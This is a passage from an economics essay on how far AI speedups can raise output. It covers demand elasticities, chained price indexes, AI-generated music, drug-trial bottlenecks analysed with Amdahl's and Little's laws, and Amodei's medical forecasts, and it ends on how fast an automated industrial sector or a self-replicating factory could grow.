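Measured elasticities are lower than "no saturation" would suggest. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for rented cloud computers. The oldest, from 2013, is 1.2, while two recent ones are 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. If these held while the price fell to a hundredth of its starting level, customers would buy about 250 times as much computing at an elasticity of 1.2, but only ten times as much at 0.5. For language models, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run elasticity just above 1 and see little scope for Jevons's paradox. That almost exactly matches Gustafson's law, which assumes an elasticity of 1. But the estimate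 is preliminary, and a short-run figure leaves out uses that customers have yet to discover.

When computing gets cheaper, a user's total cost may fall by much less. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on automated evaluation, argues that the relevant price is the total cost of a usable result, including the work around it. Suppose drafting accounts for 80 percent of the cost of a legal memo, and reading it for the other 20 percent. If AI makes drafting a hundred times cheaper, the memo's total cost falls by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/100), or 4.8. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the firm orders 4.8 times as many memos. If it is 2, the firm orders 23 times as many. Amdahl's law limits how far the total cost can fall, and so limits the growth in demand that Gustafson's law depends on.

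### Cotton before and after satiation

Demand for American cotton cloth has, at different times, responded strongly to lower prices and hardly at all. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reports that output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Some of the extra demand came from a larger and richer population, but Bessen's estimates of demand per person still give a price elasticity of 2.13 for 1810.

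By 1995 the elasticity had fallen to 0.02, so even a hundredfold price cut would have raised purchases by only about 10 percent. US mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for part of the decline, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand. His elasticity estimates for steel fall from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and those for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

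Bessen explains the pattern by ranking the uses of a product from most to least valuable and assuming people buy for every use worth more than the price. A first set of clothes is worth buying at almost any price, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most uses aren't yet worth paying for, so each cut adds many new ones. Once the price is low, people have covered nearly all their uses and further cuts add little. Bessen calls his elasticities very rough, and they depend on an assumed distribution of values, but the model follows consumption closely in all three industries.

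This is evidence for the pattern Trammell expects for new goods, where σ starts above 1 and later falls below it. It also means a larger acceleration factor can bring satiation sooner. Cotton took two centuries to become about a thousand times cheaper, adjusted for inflation. In a 2026 version of their work on language models, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of intelligence has already fallen by roughly the same factor. Demand for AI may still be far from satiated, since AI has many more possible uses than cloth. But an elasticity measured today could be out of date after a few more years of such price falls.

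### Old prices, new prices and chained prices

Even if demand grows as much as Gustafson's law assumes, the economy's growth rate depends on the prices that statisticians use to add up different goods. Suppose people spend $10 on 10 units of slow tasks and $90 on 90 units of tasks that AI will accelerate. AI then cuts the price of a fast unit from $1 to one cent, and spending shares stay constant (σ = 1). The $90 now buys 9,000 fast units, and the $10 still buys 10 slow ones.

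At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $10 + $9,000 = $9,010, a factor of 90.1. At the new prices, the original output is worth $10 + $0.90 = $10.90 and the new output is worth $100, a factor of 9.2. These are Gustafson's and Amdahl's results for the footbridge, with dollars in place of hours. Like Gustafson's hypothetical run, the calculation at old prices gives what the new output would have cost to produce with the old tools. The calculation at new prices gives how much less the original output, which is Amdahl's fixed job, costs to produce with the new tools.

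Growth at new prices is 9.2 however buyers respond, as long as they spend $100 in total, because whatever they buy is worth $100 at those prices and the original output is worth $10.90. Growth at old prices does depend on their response. It is 47.9 if σ is 0.5, and falls to 9.2 if σ is 0. The two measures agree when σ is 0 because people then buy more of everything in the same proportions, and the choice of prices matters only when the mix of goods changes.

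Both results misstate the gain to users. Each of the 8,910 additional fast units is worth at least a cent to buyers but less than $1, since they did not buy it at that price. The Laspeyres index, which uses old prices, counts all of these units at $1, and the Paasche index, which uses new prices, counts them all at one cent. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, which here is 28.8.

Statisticians can do better by following the price down in stages. They measure growth over a short period, update the prices, measure the next period, and multiply the results together. Statistics Canada compares this procedure, called chaining, to the calculation of compound interest. The table shows growth when the same hundredfold price fall happens in equal proportional steps:

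| Number of steps | Old prices in each step | New prices in each step | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 82.8 | 27.7 | 47.9 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 62.4 |
| Very many | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.1 |

When the steps are very small, total growth in each step is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by spending. The slow tasks don't grow and the fast ones have a weight of 0.9, so total output rises by a factor of s^0.9, which is 63.1 when s is 100. This matches the gain from the constant-elasticity formula, because chaining values each extra unit at about the price at which somebody was first willing to buy it.

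The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, uses the method in the last column, with a new step every year. According to its handbook chapter *Estimating Methods*, it measures each year's growth at that year's prices and at the previous year's, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies the annual results together. Until 1996, its featured measure of growth used the fixed prices of a single base year. Landefeld and Parker explain the change in *BEA’s Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*. The goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose relative prices are falling, so fixed old prices give them too much weight and overstate growth, and the overstatement increases as the base year recedes. A country that still used the old method could report a figure close to Gustafson's.

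Annual chaining works well if AI prices fall a hundredfold over ten years, giving 62.4. If the whole fall happened within one year, chaining would give 28.8. The bureau also publishes quarterly figures, but it adjusts them to agree with the annual ones, so they would not fix the problem.

Statisticians could make a larger error if they missed the price fall. For most goods they have data on spending, not on units, so they calculate quantities by dividing spending by a price index. In the example, people spend $100 both before and after AI arrives. If the price index didn't reflect the lower price of fast units, official growth would be zero.

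### Music that few people hear

AI-made music shows how far the number of units produced can diverge from their value. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. The share of streams was the same in April, when The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) put uploads at 75,000 a day, up from 10,000 little more than a year before.

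Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it withholds royalties for streams it identifies as manipulated. If 85 percent were typical, genuine plays of these tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so their small audience doesn't prove that listeners have no use for more music. Poor sound is probably not the main reason so few people hear them. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos, 97 percent of people could not tell AI-generated songs from a human one in a blind test. But 45 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out AI music, so some listeners evidently care who made a song.

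Even without these obstacles, listening time would limit the gain. A subscriber already pays nothing for an extra play, so listening is limited mainly by time, and making songs for free does not give anyone more of it. If an AI track is popular, people will mostly play it in place of another track. Listeners still gain if they enjoy the new track more, but that gain is unlikely to grow in proportion to the number of tracks.

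A statistician using old prices would value each upload at what it once cost to record a song, and would report a huge increase in music output. Dividing subscription revenue by the subscription price would show no growth from the same uploads. The second measure is closer to what most listeners have experienced, though it would miss any improvement in the music they choose.

### What the extra output is for

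Most economic studies of AI estimate how much more it could help people produce. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle asks what the higher productivity will be for. She argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, and that growth depends on problems people still want to solve. Once a technology has solved a problem, she argues, it stops driving growth, even if it remains essential.

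Coyle's examples are printing and light. Scribes in fifteenth-century Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second, a factor of more than 20,000. Yet printing is now about 0.5 percent of UK GDP and electricity generation about 2 percent. Coyle expects AI to make cognitive work cheap and its own share of GDP to shrink in the same way, while value shifts towards human relationships, trust and handmade things.

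A technology can have brought large gains even if its share of GDP is small today. People would give up far more than 2 percent of their income to avoid losing electricity. Electricity's share of GDP shows how little the economy would gain if electricity became cheaper still and people kept using it as they do now. Coyle's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that apply a very large speedup s to the present uses of AI.

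The main reply to her argument is that technology can also create new products. Cheap electricity replaced candles, but it also powered assembly lines, refrigerators and computers, which had no market when people bought electricity mainly for light. Bessen says AI could similarly create products for needs that nothing on the market meets, and he notes that past predictions of mass unemployment from technology repeatedly failed to foresee such products. Coyle agrees that AI could greatly speed up discovery, but says its effect on growth depends on how much people value what it discovers. The two positions are compatible. It is still unclear whether valuable new uses will appear as fast as demand for the old ones is satisfied.

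New goods can make people better off without raising measured growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing at 5 percent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows at 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a larger share of their money on quartets, so measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

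Chaining cannot correct this, because it tracks value reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and people keep the same spending shares as they get richer, and neither is true of real people. Trammell's examples show that GDP growth and prosperity can diverge, but not how often they will, and he does not assign probabilities to different technological futures. One of his examples is the *Canterbury Tales*, which anyone can now copy for free in unlimited numbers. Readers have used their savings to buy new books, which are still scarce, rather than to collect copies of Chaucer.

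The post *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* draws on Trammell's account to suggest that most measured growth comes from products that already account for substantial spending and whose output is still rising fast. Output of a newer product may grow quickly, but people spend too little on it to affect the total. Older products may account for a lot of spending, but people hardly want any more of them. Sustained growth of the kind Gustafson's law describes would need a steady supply of products in between, each replacing one that people have had enough of. These products would also have to rely mainly on work that AI has sped up. A new drug, for example, still needs patients, doctors and years of trials even if AI designs it in an afternoon.

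## Time to finish one project and number of projects finished

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop: two to discover the molecule and eight to test it. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, discovery takes 0.2 years and testing still takes eight, so the drug is ready after 8.2 years. The unaccelerated share f is 0.8 of the original time, and Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(0.8 + 0.2/10), or 1.22. Even instant discovery would raise the speedup only to 1/0.8, or 1.25. These round numbers are not far from real ones. *MIT Technology Review* puts human testing at seven years for a typical drug, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

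The speedup of 1.22 describes latency, the time one drug takes. Throughput, the number of drugs finished each year, can change far more. Suppose a company started five drugs a year and every drug succeeds. Each project now occupies the discovery labs for a tenth of the time, so the same labs can handle fifty starts a year. If the company can test them all, it will eventually finish fifty drugs a year.

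However, none of the additional drugs arrives before year 8.2. Until then, the company finishes only the 50 projects already under way when it got the AI.

| Years since the AI arrived | Drugs finished at the old pace | Drugs finished with 50 starts a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 140 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 640 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 150 | 1,140 | 7.6 |

After five years the AI seems to have had no effect, but after thirty the total number of projects finished is nearly eight times what it would have been without it. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore disagree about its effect because one looks five years ahead and the other thirty.

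Every new drug needs its own trials, just as every bridge on a new site needed its own survey, so the company gets ten times the yearly output only if it also buys ten times as much testing. The rise in output therefore only resembles Gustafson's law.

### Little's law

A result from the theory of queues shows how much testing that is. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, holds for any system that takes in as much as it lets out over the long run:

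Average number in the system = arrivals per year × average years each one stays

With five starts a year and eight years of testing, the company has 40 drugs in trials at any time. With fifty starts a year, it has 400 and needs ten times as many patients, clinics and staff. The discovery labs stay the same size because they still have 10 projects in progress at any time. They used to start five a year and spend two years on each, and now they start fifty and spend 0.2 years on each.

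If the company can't expand its trials, it still finishes five drugs a year. Its trials have room for 40 drugs, and only five places open each year. The labs now deliver 50 candidates a year, so 45 join a waiting list in the first year. A candidate that joins at the end of that year waits nine years to enter trials and takes more than 17 years from start to finish. Before AI, it would have taken ten.

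A sensible company would test the five most promising candidates of each fifty and drop the rest. Faster discovery then lets the company choose better candidates, and how much this helps depends on how well anyone can tell good candidates from bad ones before testing.

Wang (2026) argues in *Between Spark and Silicon* that chip designers have a similar problem, because AI agents can produce more variants of a circuit than the checking software and the engineers can examine. More candidates then lead to fewer accepted changes, because poor candidates take up checking time that good ones need. Wang has not measured this effect, but it follows for any checking process that is already at capacity.

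### What limits the number of trials

Companies test drugs on people in three phases. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III measures its effects in a large trial. Finding patients is much of the difficulty. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, that up to 80 percent of trials are delayed by enrolment. This figure is weak evidence about the typical trial, because it is a maximum and Anthropic gave it while announcing a product for running trials.

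ICON, a firm that runs trials for drug companies, planned to give Claude to 40,200 staff. If the work per trial stayed the same, running ten times as many trials would take about 400,000 people. AI can reduce that number by taking over paperwork, but it is less clear that it can take over the rest. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, expects AI to help mainly with statistics and with documents for regulators (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). He doubts it will do much for the larger job of opening hundreds or thousands of sites around the world, negotiating with each, enrolling patients and monitoring the data.

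Anthropic's founders have told investors that its models can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". If the reports take three months of an eight-year testing programme, eliminating that time would shorten testing by 3 percent. It would also free the people who write them, which would affect the number of projects finished more than the time each one takes.

Companies can hire more staff and open more clinics, but the number of willing patients still limits how many clinical trials they can fill. Suppose 2,000 people a year have a certain disease and are willing to join a trial, and each trial needs 500. Researchers can then fill four trials a year, so if companies start forty, most will have to wait for patients. The number of trials can grow much more for common diseases than for rare ones.

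Pfizer's plans are more modest than the tenfold example. According to Newsroom America, its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, wants to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage studies. Boshoff says AI is already helping, though gradually.

### When one project needs the result of another

Money and staff can add capacity, but they cannot start a project whose design depends on a result that nobody has yet. Computer scientists describe this with two bounds. The total work, T₁, is the time that one team would need to do every step alone. The critical path, T∞, is the time that the longest chain of dependent steps takes, however many teams there are. With P teams, a job takes at least T₁/P, since at best they divide the work evenly. It also takes at least T∞, since extra teams cannot shorten the chain. Richard Brent showed in 1974 that the teams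 can get fairly close to these limits. If no team sits idle while a step is ready to start, the job takes at most

T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/P

At the old speed, developing ten independent drugs takes 100 team-years of work, with a critical path of ten years. Four teams need between 25 and 32.5 years to finish all ten drugs, and 30 years if each team works on one drug at a time. Ten teams need ten years, and a hundred teams would need the same.

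Suppose a treatment goes through five generations, and the design of each depends on how patients responded to the last. All 50 years of work are on the critical path, so a second team would have nothing to do. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, each generation takes 8.2 years instead of 10, and the whole chain takes 41. A company could run ten of these chains in parallel and get ten times as many treatments, but the fifth generation in each chain would still arrive in year 41.

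For an economy, the difference between finishing each project sooner and finishing more projects affects whether AI raises the growth rate of output or its level. If each generation of a technology doubles what its users can produce, their output grows by 7.2 percent a year when a generation takes ten years, and by 8.8 percent when it takes 8.2 years. Running more chains adds to output at any given time, but the output from each chain still grows at 8.8 percent a year.

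This conclusion is weaker if designers can start the next generation before testing ends. If they learn enough after four of the eight years, the first four generations take 4.2 years each and the last takes 8.2, for a total of 25 years instead of 41. The conclusion is also weaker if a wide search leads to bigger advances. If the best of ten candidates is as much of an advance as two ordinary generations, three rounds are enough, and they take 24.6 years. Whether a wide search has this effect depends on the technology, and for drugs it again depends on how well researchers can choose candidates before testing.

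### Better candidates

Once discovery takes 0.2 years, making it ten times faster again saves only about nine weeks. Halving testing time saves four years and raises the speedup from 1.22 to 2.4. Drug companies can try to shorten testing in several ways, and AI could help with each.

The most direct way to finish more projects is to test drugs that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) examined drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI. Between 80 and 90 percent of the molecules passed Phase I, well above the industry's historical average. About 40 percent passed Phase II, roughly the historical average, though the sample was small. AI therefore seems good at designing molecules that are safe enough to continue, but no better than earlier methods at finding ones that treat the disease.

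This kind of improvement sends more drugs into later trials. Suppose a company puts 50 drugs into Phase I and the pass rate there rises from 50 to 85 percent, while the Phase II rate stays at 40 percent. The number reaching Phase II rises from 25 to about 42, and the number reaching Phase III from 10 to 17. The company gets 70 percent more drugs from the same number of starts, though none of them arrives sooner, and it pays for about 25 Phase II failures instead of 15.

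Primack and Rychlewski reported that *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in a leading journal, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They add that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, while very few of the medicines have got beyond Phase II. One of the review's authors writes in the Timmerman Report that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, while companies sell only a few thousand drugs. Finding more such molecules does little if the shortage is of something else. Santoro (2026) argues the same point in economic terms, saying that the search for molecules was never the expensive part of making a medicine, or the part where most failures occur.

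Much more effective drugs would also shorten trials by reducing the number of patients needed. A trial must be large enough to separate the drug's effect from chance, and the number of patients it needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. In the example of the disease with 2,000 volunteers a year, researchers could then fill 16 trials instead of four. This gain would depend on AI designing more effective drugs, and so far AI-designed drugs have not been shown to work better on average.

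### Overlapping stages

Companies can also begin one stage before the previous one has finished. The best-known case is the messenger RNA vaccines for Covid-19. Manufacturers partly overlapped trial phases, and governments paid factories to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), says approval took nine months and thinks two would have been possible. Nine months is about the time from the first volunteer's dose of Moderna's vaccine, in March 2020, to its emergency authorisation in the United States that December.

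Most drugs could not be tested this quickly. The disease was spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers recorded enough infections within months, and the vaccines prevented most cases, so the result was clear. Researchers testing a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease have to wait for patients to decline, and overlapping the trial phases does not shorten that wait.

Overlapping trial phases also costs more when drugs often fail. If 40 percent of drugs pass Phase II and a company starts Phase III without waiting for the results, it begins two and a half large trials for every one it would otherwise have run. Governments accepted that kind of waste during a pandemic, but a company with 400 drugs in testing would find it much harder to pay for.

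### Earlier endpoints

Researchers can shorten a trial by choosing an endpoint, the outcome the trial measures, that changes before patients recover or die. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its Phase II trial lasted twelve weeks, far too short to compare survival, so the researchers measured how much air patients could breathe out. At the high dose, this amount rose by 98 millilitres, according to Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *AI in pharma the wrong half is winning*. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and a twelve-week gain in lung capacity does not establish that patients live longer.

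In Merck and Moderna's Phase III trial of a cancer treatment, AI chooses the tumour targets for each patient. The researchers count the return of the cancer as well as death. Cancer usually returns well before it kills, so they get an answer sooner than if they counted only deaths.

US regulators can approve some drugs for serious diseases based on an early measure, and they generally require the company to confirm the benefit later. If this cut testing from eight years to six, the drug in the example would arrive after 6.2 years, a speedup of 1.6. The risk is that patients take a drug for years before anyone finds that the early measure was misleading. AI might lower this risk by finding measures that predict the final outcome better, but someone has to check those predictions against patients whose final outcome is known.

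### Simulation

Simulation can speed up discovery and, in principle, replace some of the testing, but it has been far more successful at speeding up discovery. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill often included among AI-designed drugs, came from Nimbus, a company that used software to simulate how molecules bind to proteins. The drug has since produced high rates of skin clearance in Phase III (Everson, 2026, *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*). It also beat a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison (Taylor, 2026, *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*).

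Zasocitinib is good evidence that computation can find an effective drug, but testing it took the usual time. The Japanese company Takeda agreed to buy it in December 2022, after Phase II. US regulators will decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The stage after Phase II alone will have taken more than four years.

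To replace trials, a simulation would have to predict what a drug does in a human body, and models are still poor at predicting what happens in single cells. Diving into Genetics and Genomics describes a 2025 benchmark in which five large AI models predicted how cells respond to a disturbance, such as switching off a gene. Simple linear formulas did as well as the AI models. Newer models may do better, because AI has improved a great deal since then.

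Chips give an idea of how much testing might remain even with good simulations. Engineers design every part of a chip and can simulate its logic precisely. Yet Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured, and 75 percent ran late. The companies reported these figures themselves, and many of the failures may have been small. Still, drug developers know much less about the human body, which nobody designed, than engineers know about their chips.

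### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the best-known argument that AI can overcome these delays. He predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of being developed. His argument covers both the number of projects finished (throughput) and the time each one takes (latency), and the evidence for each differs.

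Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He thinks AI could raise that rate at least tenfold. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Some discoveries came decades later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He also believes that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

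CRISPR is weaker support for this than it looks. During those 25 years, researchers had to work out that the repeated sequences belonged to an immune system, and then which molecules did the cutting. Each step relied on the one before. More talent would probably have shortened the wait, but part of it was a critical path that extra researchers couldn't have shortened.

Amodei accepts that such paths exist, and they are why he predicts a tenfold speedup and doubts that anyone could achieve a century of progress in one year. Experiments take time, and scientists have to repeat some of them because they cannot find the answer by logic alone.

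His prediction for medicine depends on how long trials take. He argues that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A drug that works very well could go from start to finish in about a year, and a few attempts would be enough. If he is right, five dependent generations take five years, but they take 41 if testing still takes eight years. A decade would then have room for only one generation, however many drugs companies develop side by side. Medicine could therefore fall far short of a century's progress even if his estimate of throughput is correct. Laboratory biology has a better chance, since many experiments take days or weeks. A researcher whose experiments take two weeks can complete about 260 of them in ten years, each building on the last.

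In September 2026 Amodei repeated the prediction, saying that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). According to the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网, 2026), he made this conditional on using AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. That condition matters because the ceiling of 1.25 applies only as long as testing stays at its old speed. In a November video for prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The company's founders were more cautious in a letter quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Can AI cure cancer?*, writing that AI could "potentially" cure such diseases.

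Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timeline impossible, and several doctors also objected. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reported that drug company executives doubt AI can get around trials and regulatory approval. *MIT Technology Review* calculated that if human testing takes seven years, drugs meant to end these diseases by late 2036 must enter trials by late 2029, which would leave researchers no time to learn from one generation of drugs before designing the next. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that came out of Google's AI research, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not yet tested a drug on people.

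The critics are right that today's trials rule out the prediction, but Amodei always argued that trials would become much shorter. Covid-19 showed that trials can be short when a treatment works very well and results come quickly. Some cancer drugs might meet both conditions, because doctors can see within weeks whether a tumour is shrinking. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's could meet only the first, because a trial has to last until some untreated patients become ill. Amodei recognised a version of this problem in 2024, when he wrote that researchers would need a faster way to learn whether anti-ageing drugs work, because ageing takes decades. A reliable early marker of Alzheimer's could provide one for that disease, but without it, Alzheimer's is very unlikely to be a thing of the past by 2036.

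An approved cure also has to reach patients. Amodei argues that medicine delivers its advances better than most fields, and for rich countries he is probably right. But smallpox, his own example of a defeated disease, was not eradicated worldwide until 1980, 184 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination.

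## Whether an automated part of the economy can grow without the rest

If AI and robots ran the mines, power stations and machine shops, these industries could supply one another and expand while hospitals and law firms stayed the same size. Slow clinical trials, for example, need not hold back a machine-tool factory, because it does not use the drugs being tested. Barak's bound of 1/(1 − x) assumes fixed proportions between all sectors, but steel mills can grow without more nursing because they do not use it as an input.

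### A network of industries

In January 2026, a manufacturing engineer argued to Barak that an automated part of the economy could grow without the rest. The engineer described the economy as a graph that links each industry to the ones it buys from, whereas Barak's bound treats it more like a pipeline in which every stage has to widen together. During the industrial revolution, factory output grew far more than farm output, and new farm machinery freed workers for the factories. The engineer accepted the bound as an approximation for small changes but argued that large ones alter the economy's structure. An automated core of mining and manufacturing could grow until it ran short of raw materials or of inputs it had to buy from outside, such as chips.

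A commenter replied that industries are too closely connected for a group of them to split off. Nearly every product depends on steel, concrete or copper wire within about three steps of its supply chain. A self-contained industrial zone in the Australian outback would have to make almost all of these materials about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. It would have to match the economy of a large country, and would then contain most of the sectors it was meant to do without.

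The engineer answered that, for now, most of the links lead back to labour. If the number of factories, trains and mines doubled overnight, nobody would be available to run the new ones. The engineer conceded that Barak's bound holds at first, but thought it would stop holding once AI could design industrial machinery and keep automated production lines running, because the core could then make more and more of its own inputs. The core would be very large, but far smaller than today's manufacturing, which mostly makes consumer goods.

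The commenter is right that the core would have to be very large, but a link to steel slows the core only if steel production is slow to expand. Because the connections are dense, the core has to include nearly all the staples, and one missing staple can hold up everything else, but the core doesn't have to include hospitals. Its growth depends on how much it must still buy from slow sectors and how much those sectors can sell it.

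### A cap set by outside purchases

Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year, of which $200 billion comes from an automated sector and $800 billion from a slow one. The automated sector has to buy inputs worth 1 percent of its output from the slow sector, so it now spends $2 billion on them. The slow sector could sell it at most $80 billion. If Y is the automated sector's output, f the outside share of its cost and M the most that the slow sector can sell it, then fY cannot exceed M, and

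Y ≤ M/f

Automated output can therefore reach $8 trillion, which is 100 times the $80 billion and 40 times its starting level. Barak's bound would allow only a 25 percent rise for the whole country. The outside share corresponds to f in Amdahl's law, but it is a share of the automated sector's costs rather than of total spending in the economy. Health care, for example, can be a large share of a country's spending but a tiny share of its copper mines' costs.

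Halving the outside share to 0.5 percent doubles the cap to $16 trillion, which gives a sector that doubles every year one more year of growth. If the slow sector can't sell more than $80 billion, the automated sector can keep doubling after it reaches the cap only by halving its outside share every year. If the slow sector's sales rise by 2 percent a year, the cap does too.

These figures use starting prices. As machines become abundant, they get cheaper relative to the outside inputs, which then take a larger share of revenue. If the relative price of the automated sector's output fell to a hundredth of its starting level, the same outside inputs would take all of the sector's revenue. The sector could use less of them or find substitutes, but it could not keep expanding profitably with its original mix of inputs.

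### How fast machines could copy themselves

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models in which this outside share falls to zero. They conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, set out what an automated sector needs to grow without the rest of the economy. Under their "self-replication condition", robot makers find it profitable to automate their own production once other machinery is cheap enough. The cost of robots then depends on the cost of machinery rather than on wages, so output can keep growing without new technology. It isn't enough for robots to be able to do every task. In one example they can, but employers always keep some people because the first person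 added to an all-robot crew raises output so much, so robot makers would still depend on human labour.

How fast an industry can grow depends on how much equipment it needs and how much output it has left after covering materials and worn-out equipment. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires equipment worth 80 cents. That leaves 40 cents, enough to increase the equipment by half in a year. If the industry reinvests this surplus continuously, it grows at a rate of 50 percent a year and doubles in about 17 months.

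Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied this reasoning to about 400 US industries. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used government tables for 2017 that record what each industry buys from every other. He assumed that AI could do all human work, but that production methods otherwise stayed the same. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to find the mix of industries that can expand fastest when each supplies the others. The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds one obstacle at a time:

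| Assumptions, each added to those above | Years to double, plants run as they are now | Years to double, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing have to be built | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more costly | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes a month to arrive, buildings six | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

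Robots and data centres make up only about 2 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix, so a tenfold increase in their price would lengthen the doubling time only from 1.2 years to 2.1, if plants run as they do now. Machinery makes up 17 percent of output in that mix, compared with about 1 percent of the US economy today.

Today's economy would need several years to change its mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that machinery and metals could double within months, but that energy, which every industry needs, would take longer. With half of output saved and a six-month building delay, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. The calculation assumes a fully automated economy from the start.

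*The Industrial Explosion* reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but estimates that self-replicating robots could double in about a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months in 2025, though only about 16,000 were made that year. People designed those robots and ran the factories, so this growth does not show that robots can expand their own production.

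Binder also considers faster methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months if producers redesign their methods for cheap robot labour. They might even return to old methods, since a steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern mill but less of the machinery that a robot economy has to copy. The fourth part, on energy, describes solar power systems that could double in ten days to a month, using flimsy panels built to last a year. Binder does not claim that the whole economy could grow this fast, because vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains.

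The estimates of one to three years are the most useful because they rely on production methods that already exist. They make a strong case that equipment would not be too slow to reproduce itself. Binder assumes that AI could run every step without people, so the estimates do not establish that it could.

### The last few percent

Engineers who plan factories on the Moon have studied the same problem because everything they cannot make there has to come from Earth. They use "closure" to mean the fraction of its own needs that a factory can supply. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), from a NASA study, considers a 100-ton factory that could copy itself in a year, and says it is hard to imagine the largest projects working with less than 100 percent closure of materials and energy.

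*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) discusses a factory design with 80 percent closure. Such a factory weighing 100 tons would need 20 tons from Earth for each copy. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the next doubling would require more than 20,000 tons from Earth. Raising closure to 99 percent would cut that to about 1,000 tons, but the factory would need more kinds of equipment and so would be heavier.

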